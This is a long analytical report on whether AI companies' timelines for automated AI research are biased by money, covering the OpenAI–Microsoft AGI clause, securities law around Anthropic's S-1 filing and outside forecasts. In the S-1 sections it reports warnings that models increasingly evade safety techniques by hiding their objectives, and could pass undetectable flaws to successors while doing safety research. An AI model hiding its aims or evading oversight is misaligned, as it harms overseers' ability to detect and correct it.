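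A company can comply with all of these rules without publishing how much of its research AI does, how much AI has sped up that research, or when it expects an automated researcher. In January 2026, CSET similarly criticized the new transparency laws for not focusing on indicators of automated AI research.

Companies also decide how much they promise under these laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with such laws contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the framework gives regulators little to enforce on the uses of AI that matter most for automated research.

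### A contract that depended on a declaration

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft, the company's largest early investor, had a licence to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. OpenAI could therefore escape part of the deal by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft wanted the declaration to come late or never.

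The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a second test for AGI, which required systems capable of generating about $100 billion of profit. That protected Microsoft, because a board can interpret a phrase such as "most economically valuable work" more loosely than a profit figure.

Both sides spoke in line with their interests. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel in February 2025 that self-declared AGI milestones were "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In June 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI hadn't published an internal paper sorting AI into five levels of general capability, and that some people thought it could complicate a later declaration of AGI. Papers also stall for ordinary reasons, so this is only suggestive evidence of a commercial motive.

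Musk thought the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft encouraged OpenAI to understate its progress. In a lawsuit filed in February 2024, he claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI and that a board under Microsoft's influence would have every reason to delay saying so. Few experts thought GPT-4 qualified. But such a clause can encourage understatement even if the company would gain on paper from declaring AGI, when it depends on its partner's money and data centres.

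OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the clause on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI announced its target of March 2028. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would also stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI.

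That last term was still valuable. Press reports put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%, which would be $21 billion of the $105 billion OpenAI expects in 2027, so OpenAI had a strong reason to want AGI verified early. The panel made it much harder for OpenAI to act on that reason alone. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI gave it a reason to want investors impressed, even while it resisted a formal declaration.

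In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the remaining conflict. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, so declaring AGI would no longer save OpenAI those payments. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. The clause can't explain what OpenAI has said about automated research since then, though it may have influenced how carefully both companies used the term "AGI" before.

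### Can a competing company afford to hide progress?

Many people doubt that AI companies understate anything important. A company that hid a breakthrough would raise money at a lower valuation, lose recruits to a rival that sounded more successful, and risk that rival announcing the same breakthrough first. Staff move between companies and talk to friends elsewhere, so the secret probably wouldn't last. An agreement among all the companies to play down progress would be even harder to keep, because any of them could gain by breaking it.

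This is a good argument against hiding results for long, but a company can advertise a result and hide the method, as Anthropic did in November. It can also sound confident to investors in private and cautious in public. Competition for customers also matters less to a company that already has more demand than it can serve, as Anthropic says it does.

Companies keep their best models to themselves for a time. METR counted three unreleased Anthropic models, trained between July and October 2026, that helped produce the speed-up. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could think progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is clear when the internal models are included. But a company has to test a model before selling it, so the delay doesn't show that Anthropic wanted outsiders to expect a later date.

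The METR investigation is the closest thing to a direct test of concealment. If Anthropic had been hiding its progress, reviewers with inside access should have found much more than it had admitted. They estimated a twofold speed-up, while Anthropic had publicly put it at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier. Some of that gap could be understatement, but newer models and different methods could also account for it. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. However, METR studied the pace of research rather than anyone's private forecast, and no outside group has published a comparable investigation of OpenAI, Google or Meta.

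No document or whistleblower has yet shown that an AI company privately expected automated research sooner than it told the public. Outsiders who expected slower progress often didn't believe what the companies were already saying. thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic had published a higher figure before METR finished its work.

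## What do companies say when investors can sue over it?

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States can owe investors billions of dollars for a false statement in its S-1, even if everyone who worked on the document believed it. An executive who says the same thing on a podcast takes a much smaller risk. During 2026 Anthropic wrote about AI that builds AI in essays, safety documents and its S-1. Comparing these documents gives some idea of which claims the company was prepared to defend in court.

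### What buyers can sue over

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of a security sue if its registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or was misleading because it left one out. They usually don't have to prove that the company knew about the error or that they relied on the statement. Directors, the executives who sign the document and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, but unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing that they checked it with reasonable care.

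Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $50 because a false statement came to light, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else, such as a general fall in technology shares, caused part of the drop. By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

Many buyers would have trouble suing, though. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a buyer must show that her shares came from the registered offering. That is easy for someone who got them directly from the banks, but it may be impossible for someone who bought on the stock exchange, because nobody can tell registered shares from employees' shares once both are trading. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to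 The Tech Portal.

Buyers have at most three years from the offering to sue, so Anthropic's buyers have until November 2029 at the latest. They could therefore still sue over a promise for 2028 after that year had ended.

### Forecasts, opinions and vague optimism

In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbour" for forecasts by companies that already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It protects a forecast if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors suing can't prove that the company knew it was false. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so a company that wrote "we expect to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028" would have less protection in the S-1 filing for its initial public offering than in an annual report a year later.

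A company selling shares for the first time can still rely on an older doctrine, developed by judges, under which specific warnings can protect the optimistic parts of a prospectus. In 1993 a federal appeals court applied it to bonds that had paid for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus had expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to cover its debts, and it didn't. The court rejected the investors' claims because the prospectus had also explained in detail why the casino might fail.

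Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. In its amended S-1, Anthropic expressed the belief that "our investments in safety techniques will enable us to manage these risks", as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If its own safety staff had privately advised the opposite, a buyer of its shares could argue that Anthropic should have disclosed that advice.

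Courts dismiss the vaguest optimism as "puffery", talk too general for any reasonable investor to rely on. In 2009 an appeals court ruled that JPMorgan's description of its risk management as "highly disciplined" was puffery. OpenAI's claim of "strong progress" towards an automated researcher would probably qualify too. Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026 would not, because anyone with the records could check it. A company therefore takes more legal risk with a precise claim about the present than with a hopeful claim about the future, although the precise claim is more useful to readers.

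Shareholders sometimes sue over a date. In June 2025, some Apple shareholders sued the company, claiming it had misled them about how soon Siri would get advanced AI features. They could point to particular features Apple had promised. OpenAI's phrase "significant fraction of our research" would be much harder to test in court.

### The quiet period

The law also restricts what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares. The company may not offer shares to the general public until it publicly files its registration statement, and the SEC can treat publicity that raises investors' interest as an offer. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft registration statement in June, it relied on a rule that allows little more than the basic facts of a planned sale, and it stressed that the notice was not an offer.

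Google ran into these restrictions in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders shortly before its share sale. Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus, which made the company liable for what the founders had said in it.

The 2005 reform that Shroff and colleagues studied made the rules clearer. Statements a company makes more than 30 days before its public filing generally don't count as offers if they don't mention the sale. Within the 30 days, an unlisted company may keep publishing the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers. The matching exemption for forecasts covers only companies that already report to the SEC.

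For Anthropic, the 30 days began on 26 September. *When AI builds itself*, Amodei's call for a slowdown, the claim that Claude led 26% of research work and the Opus 5.5 system card all came out before then, the last of them four days earlier. The timing could have been carefully planned or a coincidence, but Anthropic had decided to publish on the subject before it submitted its draft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 7 May that the company had committed to releasing more detailed information about how AI tools had sped up its work.

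OpenAI hadn't publicly filed by November, so it was freer to repeat its March 2028 target. If it stops mentioning the date a few weeks before a listing in 2027, legal advice alone could explain the silence, so the silence wouldn't be good evidence that the company has lost confidence.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the public must have at least 15 days to read a company's S-1 and all its confidential drafts before the company starts its road show, the series of presentations at which it pitches its shares. Anthropic began its road show exactly 15 days after filing. Buyers can also sue over false statements in a recorded road show, but the seller can defend itself by showing it took reasonable care.

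### The regulator's cases about AI

The SEC has brought several cases against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000. According to the SEC, Delphia had told clients that its AI used their personal data to choose investments, when it had no such system. Presto Automation settled in January 2025 over its claim that its drive-through voice system removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders still needed human help.

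The closest case to a false claim about an automated coder or researcher involved a shopping app called Nate. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. Fraud law applies to private companies, as Nate was and OpenAI is, but the authorities or investors have to prove more than an honest mistake.

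All of these cases were about what a product could already do. They are a warning to a company that overstates the share of research its AI completes, but they offer investors little help against one that names an over-optimistic year. To prove that a forecast was fraudulent, an investor would need evidence that the company didn't believe it, such as an internal plan with a different date.

### What Anthropic filed in October

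The S-1 that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS that companies going public commonly list a great many risks. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

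In its filing, Anthropic described AI that builds AI as both a source of profit and a danger. The source of profit was the plan for "closing the loop" that thezvi highlighted. In its list of risks, the company wrote that near-future models could substantially automate AI development and then advance in ways that made them harder to oversee, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Models could also pass their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

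Anthropic was particularly concerned about safety research. Nolan quotes its statement that Claude models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A model with bad aims could therefore interfere with the work meant to detect those aims. The company added that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they shared its aims "may decline as a result".

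### The amendment of 2 November

A week later Anthropic filed an amended version with new figures and a much more direct warning. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold its Responsible Scaling Policy sets for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company hadn't found that any current model crossed the threshold and was still assessing the data.

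According to the Romanian report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to foresee significant accelerations in its own progress and might fail again. One reason is that the evidence arrives late. Suppose a company completes a model every two months, each normally scoring 2.5 points higher than the last, and any score could be off by 3 points. If the gain per model doubles, the next model will score only 2.5 points above the old trend, which could be measurement error. The third will score 7.5 points above it, but by then the company will have been progressing at the faster pace for six months.

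The amendment also included a limit on the business plan. Anthropic didn't expect that it could safely let Claude design and build successive generations of its most powerful models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to keep people in charge.

This fits awkwardly with a plan to close the loop. If "closing the loop" means removing people from the process altogether, Anthropic told investors that its business depended on something it didn't expect to be able to do safely. A more charitable reading is that the company needs AI to do most of the research and expects people to keep directing it. Investors could then get most of the faster progress they were paying for, but human supervisors would limit its speed.

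"More than 90%" is a low bound on Claude's share of the code, which is much easier to defend in court than an exact figure. The filing reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A quarter earlier, Anthropic had reported eight times as much for a typical engineer. Some of the jump may come from using an average, which a few people running hundreds of agents could pull up. If people were still writing as much code as they did in 2024, Claude's share would have to be about 98% (44 parts in 45), which is consistent with "more than 90%".

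Business Standard also reports from the amendment that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, overtook its monthly staff costs in April 2026 and rose more than 250-fold between January and September. The comparison overstates Claude's use relative to staff costs, because Anthropic doesn't pay customer prices and left stock awards out of the staff costs. The figures show how quickly staff adopted Claude, but not how much useful research came of it.

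### How the filing compares with the essays

| Date in 2026 | Where the statement appeared | What Anthropic or its leaders claimed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Jack Clark's personal forecast | Roughly 60% chance by the end of 2028 that AI builds its successor with no human involvement |
| 4 June | *When AI builds itself* | "We are not there yet", but it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for |
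| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | No sustained doubling of progress due to AI |
| 26 October | S-1 | Near-future models could substantially automate AI development |
| 2 November | First amendment | The company may imminently meet its threshold |
| 10 November | Road show video | Claude will find ways to save computing "entirely by itself" |
| 19 November | Amodei's message on listing day | Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe |

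The system card and the amendment, published six weeks apart, can both be accurate even though they seem to conflict, because the card described the effect AI had already had and the amendment was about future models. The effect would have to grow by only a third, from 1.5 to 2, to count as a doubling. Still, someone who read only the system card would have had little reason to expect a warning of imminence before Christmas.

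The amendment to Anthropic's S-1 made a bolder claim than the June essay did about how soon AI would speed up research. If fear of lawsuits had made the company play down its progress, the S-1 should have been more cautious than the essays. The amendment gave neither a year nor a probability, however. Clark is the only one in the table to have given both, and he did so outside any filing.

The reason for the change between October and November is less clear. The SEC's staff often ask a company to support its claims or say more about its risks, according to an analysis in the National Law Review, so a question from them may have led to the new passage. New evidence is at least as plausible an explanation. METR published its findings on the company's faster progress three days after the amendment, and McCandlish promised the same day that Anthropic would soon report where it stood against its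 own policy, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic would have taken a serious legal risk by selling shares that month without mentioning the threshold.

Anthropic's public statements about slowing down were bolder than its filing. According to thezvi's reading, the filing made any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. Amodei attached no such condition to his listing-day promise, which he made after investors had paid for their shares. Hindustan Times reported that he also said Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure". The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can hold back one unsafe model without slowing the whole field. A court would probably find the listing-day promise too vague to enforce.

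### Did the filing play down the danger?

thezvi thought the S-1 played down the danger "quite a lot". He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, treated the problem of controlling AI as an ordinary engineering matter, and tried to sound like a normal company. He also thought it understated how much it would sacrifice for safety.

The wording supports thezvi's criticism. Anthropic wrote that concerns about catastrophic or existential risk had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", along with regulators and others. A reader wouldn't guess from that sentence that the people inside the organisation include its chief executive, who, according to Nolan, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The 93 pages of risks don't refute the criticism, because a company can describe a danger at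 length without revealing how likely its leaders think it is.

However, he wrote on 28 October, before the amendment. The warnings Anthropic added on 2 November are in the first person and describe its own failures and estimates. They address part of his complaint about automated research, but not his complaint about extinction.

### Why a warning can be cheap

The amendment is hard to interpret mainly because the law rewards a company for warning investors about almost everything. Suppose that leaving out the warning would add $5 billion to Anthropic's legal bill if the company crossed its threshold and its shares fell, and that including it would lower the proceeds of the sale by 0.1%, or about $79 million. Anthropic should include the warning if the chance of both events happening is above 1.6%. If investors hear the warning as good news, including it doesn't lower the proceeds, so even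 a remote possibility is worth mentioning.

Court decisions also help explain why Anthropic admitted its past failures. Some US appeals courts have found that a company misleads investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical when the problem has already happened. In 2021 one of them allowed a case to proceed against Google's parent company, which had warned in general terms about privacy problems after discovering one. Once Anthropic knew it had missed earlier accelerations, writing only that it might miss one in the future would have been risky.

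Inc. Russia suggested that such frightening statements might be partly marketing, though it accepted that Claude's abilities had improved sharply that year. The law does little to prevent this kind of marketing. If a company warned that AI would soon improve itself and nothing happened, an investor who bought shares because of the warning would find it hard to sue, since the company had presented self-improvement as a reason for caution.

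In the section that describes its business, Anthropic told investors that using Claude internally was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". If that pace had not increased, investors could sue over the exaggeration. A company has reason to overstate an acceleration in the risk section and to be careful about it in the business section, so a claim made in both is more believable than one made only in the risk section.

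The warning of imminence is also partly a statement of fact, because Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates pointed to the threshold. Investors' lawyers could demand to see those estimates, so the warning is good evidence that the estimates existed, though weaker evidence that they were right.

Eight days later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reported. The warning was therefore more than routine caution, although Anthropic was the judge in both cases and may already have known on 2 November what its assessment would conclude. METR's independent finding is stronger evidence, because METR was not selling shares. From 10 November, a prospectus that still said Anthropic "may" meet the threshold would have been out of date, so the company had a strong legal reason to update the passage before it sold the shares on 18 November.

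### What investors paid

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Press valuations of the company that month ranged from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, mostly because reports used different share prices and share counts. About 13 billion shares existed after the offering, or about 18 billion including employees' options and restricted shares (the "fully diluted" count).

| Share price | Value of existing shares | Fully diluted value |
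|---|---|---|
| $70, bottom of the range set on 10 November | $0.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $78, top of that range | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| $83, offer price | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $111.50, first trade | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| About $97, first day's close | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| About $89, second day's close | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

The $1.02 trillion in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) and the $2 trillion in headlines nine days later therefore differ much less than they seem. The Tech Portal reports that people had discussed a $2 trillion valuation in early October. Anthropic reached that value on the fully diluted count, but only for part of its first day.

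Investors paid more than the price range even though Anthropic had warned them about imminent acceleration, and even though about 80 researchers, executives and academics had called the company reckless the day before trading began. The critics were concerned about AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, valued the shares at $92. Among the risks, he emphasised the need for rapid growth, the cost of running the models and the uncertain competition.

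SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, had sold its shares in June at $135, and they opened 11% higher, compared with 34% for Anthropic's. The difference shows little about what investors thought of automated research, since SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet access. Because both companies are now listed, they report to the SEC, so the safe harbour can cover their later forecasts if they add proper warnings. If Amodei names a year for an automated AI researcher on a call with investors in 2027, he will have more legal protection than if he had named it in the prospectus.

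## Are the companies' dates biased, judged against outsiders and results?

If money leads AI companies to name dates that are too early, people with less to gain should name later ones, and the promised systems should tend to arrive late. Both predictions can be checked, but the results are hard to interpret. Company researchers know things that outsiders don't, so a gap between their forecasts could come from knowledge as easily as from money. Also, very few of the announced dates have passed.

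### Company researchers and academics

The most direct comparison comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, shortly before OpenAI announced its dates. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other technology firms and nonprofits. All spoke anonymously, so the company staff could not use their answers to impress investors or recruits.

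Most company staff saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research by steadily improving current systems. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Former company staff had mixed views. Only two of the 25 people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, so the groups disagreed mainly about how much work remained. Field and colleagues didn't collect dates, so their study can't show how many years apart the groups' forecasts were.

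Participants explained the split in different ways. Some company staff thought that firm believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for AI companies, while sceptics thought that companies exaggerate because they depend on investors. But academics also have reasons to sound doubtful. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough, and a doctoral student said that raising an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If company staff lean a year too early and academics a year too late, their dates will be two years apart even though each group is off by only one.

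A professor in China reported that Chinese AI companies want to make money from applications and rarely think about self-improving AI. If he is right, commercial pressure alone doesn't make companies talk about imminent automation, and the beliefs common in Silicon Valley matter too. But he was one person describing companies he didn't work for.

The sample was also small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Claude, Anthropic's own model, sorted the interview transcripts into positions such as "clear path" and "major obstacles".

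### Forecasters who don't sell AI

Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to speak freely after leaving OpenAI in 2024, so he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to cancel such shares, so he may still own them. He went on to found the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

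His group has other interests too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one member of the team worked for an investment firm that had bought into Anthropic early. People who warn about AI also get more attention and donations when the danger seems close.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. *AI 2027* depicted coding agents setting off an intelligence explosion in 2027. By the start of 2026, his median date for an automated coder (the date he thought it as likely to arrive before as after) was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. They say an automated coder has arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is a slightly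 lower bar than doing all the engineers' work, because a company could prefer its AI to its engineers even if losing a few of them would hurt it badly.

In November, after METR published its findings about Anthropic, the whole group decided that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his own median had been about 2030.

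Forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute are much later. The institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting mostly political and economic events, when general AI would exist. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that general AI arrives before 2100.

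| Forecaster | When they said it | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025; repeated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | Roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | April 2026 | A company would give up its engineers before its AI coders | Mid-2028 (median) |
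| Lifland | April 2026 | A company would give up its engineers before its AI coders | Mid-2030 (median) |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
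| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's target looked biased by this comparison, because OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher more than a year and a half before Kokotajlo expected even an automated coder. By November, OpenAI hadn't moved its target, but Kokotajlo's group now expected a system at least as strong as OpenAI's automated researcher to arrive slightly before OpenAI's date. A gap between a company's date and an outsider's forecast is a poor measure of bias when the forecast changes this much.

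The disagreement among people who don't sell AI is much larger. The institute's experts put the chance of general AI before 2100 at 80%, so a forecaster who shared both their median views would give it a 40% chance by 2050. The AI Futures forecasters put the chance of a similar system before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The institute surveyed its experts months before METR's report, and some may have changed their minds since. Even so, these groups' forecasts are more than twenty years apart, and financial interest in an AI company can explain very little of that gap.

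### Exaggeration, inside information or selection?

If company researchers were exaggerating in public, they would probably give later dates in private. Kokotajlo wrote in April that some company researchers he respected expected automated AI research sooner than he did, and that they said the same in private. He gave their view only a little weight because many other researchers expected it later. The anonymous staff whom Field and colleagues interviewed also thought the path to automation was clear. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary researchers mean what they say, but weaker evidence about chief executives, who have far more to gain and whose private conversations rarely become public.

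Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of its leaders' old emails public. The best-known ones are about who would control the company and how to pay for its research, and they don't reveal a private date for automated research. In one from January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building AI, but that openness was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with hiring. Leaders who chose a public position on openness partly to attract recruits might have chosen public dates for the same reason, but the email doesn't show that they did.

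METR's investigation of Anthropic was close to an experiment on inside information, because METR's staff had expected much less acceleration than they found. thezvi writes that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that had occurred. Informed outsiders moved towards the insiders' view when they saw what insiders could see, as we would expect if much of the gap between their views came from information.

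Other outsiders were less impressed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each step in AI progress has required more research spending than the last. They think rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR attributed most of it to AI and had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic's redactions keep readers from fully checking METR's reasoning. The forecasters who changed their dates after the report also all relied on the same source about one company.

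Selection probably explains more of the split between companies and universities. Many of the academics in the interviews doubted that current models could have original ideas, and people with such doubts are less likely to join an AI company. The academics could study that question without access to a company's records. Former employees could help separate selection from the influence of owning shares, since they went through the same selection and many later sold their shares. But four former employees with mixed views are too few to settle the question, and people who leave AI companies often do so because they disagree with their colleagues.

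### Five claims that have fallen due

A company's dates can also be compared with what happened. No company's date for a full automated AI researcher has passed yet, so the table covers claims about coding, research and scientific discovery.

| Claim | Due | Who judged it, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: Meta would probably have an AI that works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Zuckerberg, who said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected | Apparently missed |
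| Amodei, March 2025: AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Anthropic, by its own share of code | Missed for the industry; 8 to 12 months late at Anthropic on a strict measure |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI might write essentially all code within twelve months | March 2026 | Anthropic, by its own share of code | Missed |
| Altman, October 2025: AI would make small discoveries in 2026 and perhaps big ones in 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | Mathematicians, including the Clay institute | Met, perhaps early |
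| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI, by its own measurements | Declared met |

Amodei made his forecasts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He expected programmers to keep choosing what to build and how to design it, so he wasn't predicting an automated coder. It wasn't clear whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. Even at Google, which had access to some of the best coding agents, agents wrote about half of the company's code, its finance chief told investors in February 2026.

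If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, whether his 90% forecast came true on time depends on how the company counts. In October 2025, he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline about that report, mixing up a broader measure with the narrower one of merged code. Anthropic's filing put the share above 90% in September 2026. On the narrower measure, Claude seems to have passed 90% between May and September 2026, after the forecast's deadline of September 2025.

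The forecast also left out code quality. According to The Decoder, Anthropic admitted that the code Claude wrote in late 2025 was somewhat worse than what its engineers wrote. A company can reach 90% sooner if it accepts worse code, so even an accurate percentage wouldn't show that AI had become as useful as Amodei implied.

Altman erred in the other direction. He expected only small discoveries in 2026, but OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof that September. If the proof holds despite the mismatch between its written and computer-checked versions, a big discovery came two years earlier than he had expected, even though he had every reason to promise one soon.

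### How OpenAI judged its research intern

In October 2025, Harvey reported the first target as an "intern-level research assistant". That phrase doesn't specify how long a task the system should be able to do, how often it should succeed or how much help it may have. In September 2026, OpenAI published a definition in the same report in which it declared the target met. Altman had mentioned hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but the definition didn't require them.

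By that definition, the claim is believable. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, but a human intern also needs help. The target is flexible enough to be very hard to miss, though, because the definition includes some tasks that take a skilled person a few days, and "can carry out" could mean that agents usually succeed at these or that they have succeeded once.

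OpenAI measured success with an AI classifier and left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents attempted 100 tasks, and 40 clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. OpenAI's method may be reasonable, since there is often no way to tell how a task ended, but the reported rate could be much too high or too low.

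Some of OpenAI's other evidence is harder to distort. Attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours that several of its teams held to help researchers fix failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Requests in a main technical support channel also fell, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. Researchers had no obvious reason to ask colleagues for less help unless agents were solving more of their problems. But troubleshooting is much narrower than running a project, and OpenAI reported that high-level planning remained a tiny part of what its agents produced.

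OpenAI's most striking figure was 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

OpenAI made its claim on the same weekend that its chief scientist, Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If OpenAI had wanted only to impress investors, it would probably have timed the warning for a different weekend.

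In July, OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped to train a smaller one, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, noticed that the 81-page system card, a safety report, doesn't mention this. The omission may be innocent, but readers of the advertisement would have got a stronger impression of AI's role in research than readers of the system card.

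*2027*, a post on the personal blog The Random Archivist, reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, a less convenient admission because that rating requires stronger security. If the report is correct, the rating makes the earlier claim about the intern somewhat more believable.

Companies that grade themselves can also underrate their models. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. The mistake was small and, if anything, made Claude look less capable.

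### Outside tests of AI research

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could already do what companies expect of an automated researcher. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to processors and the internet. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would grade a conference submission.

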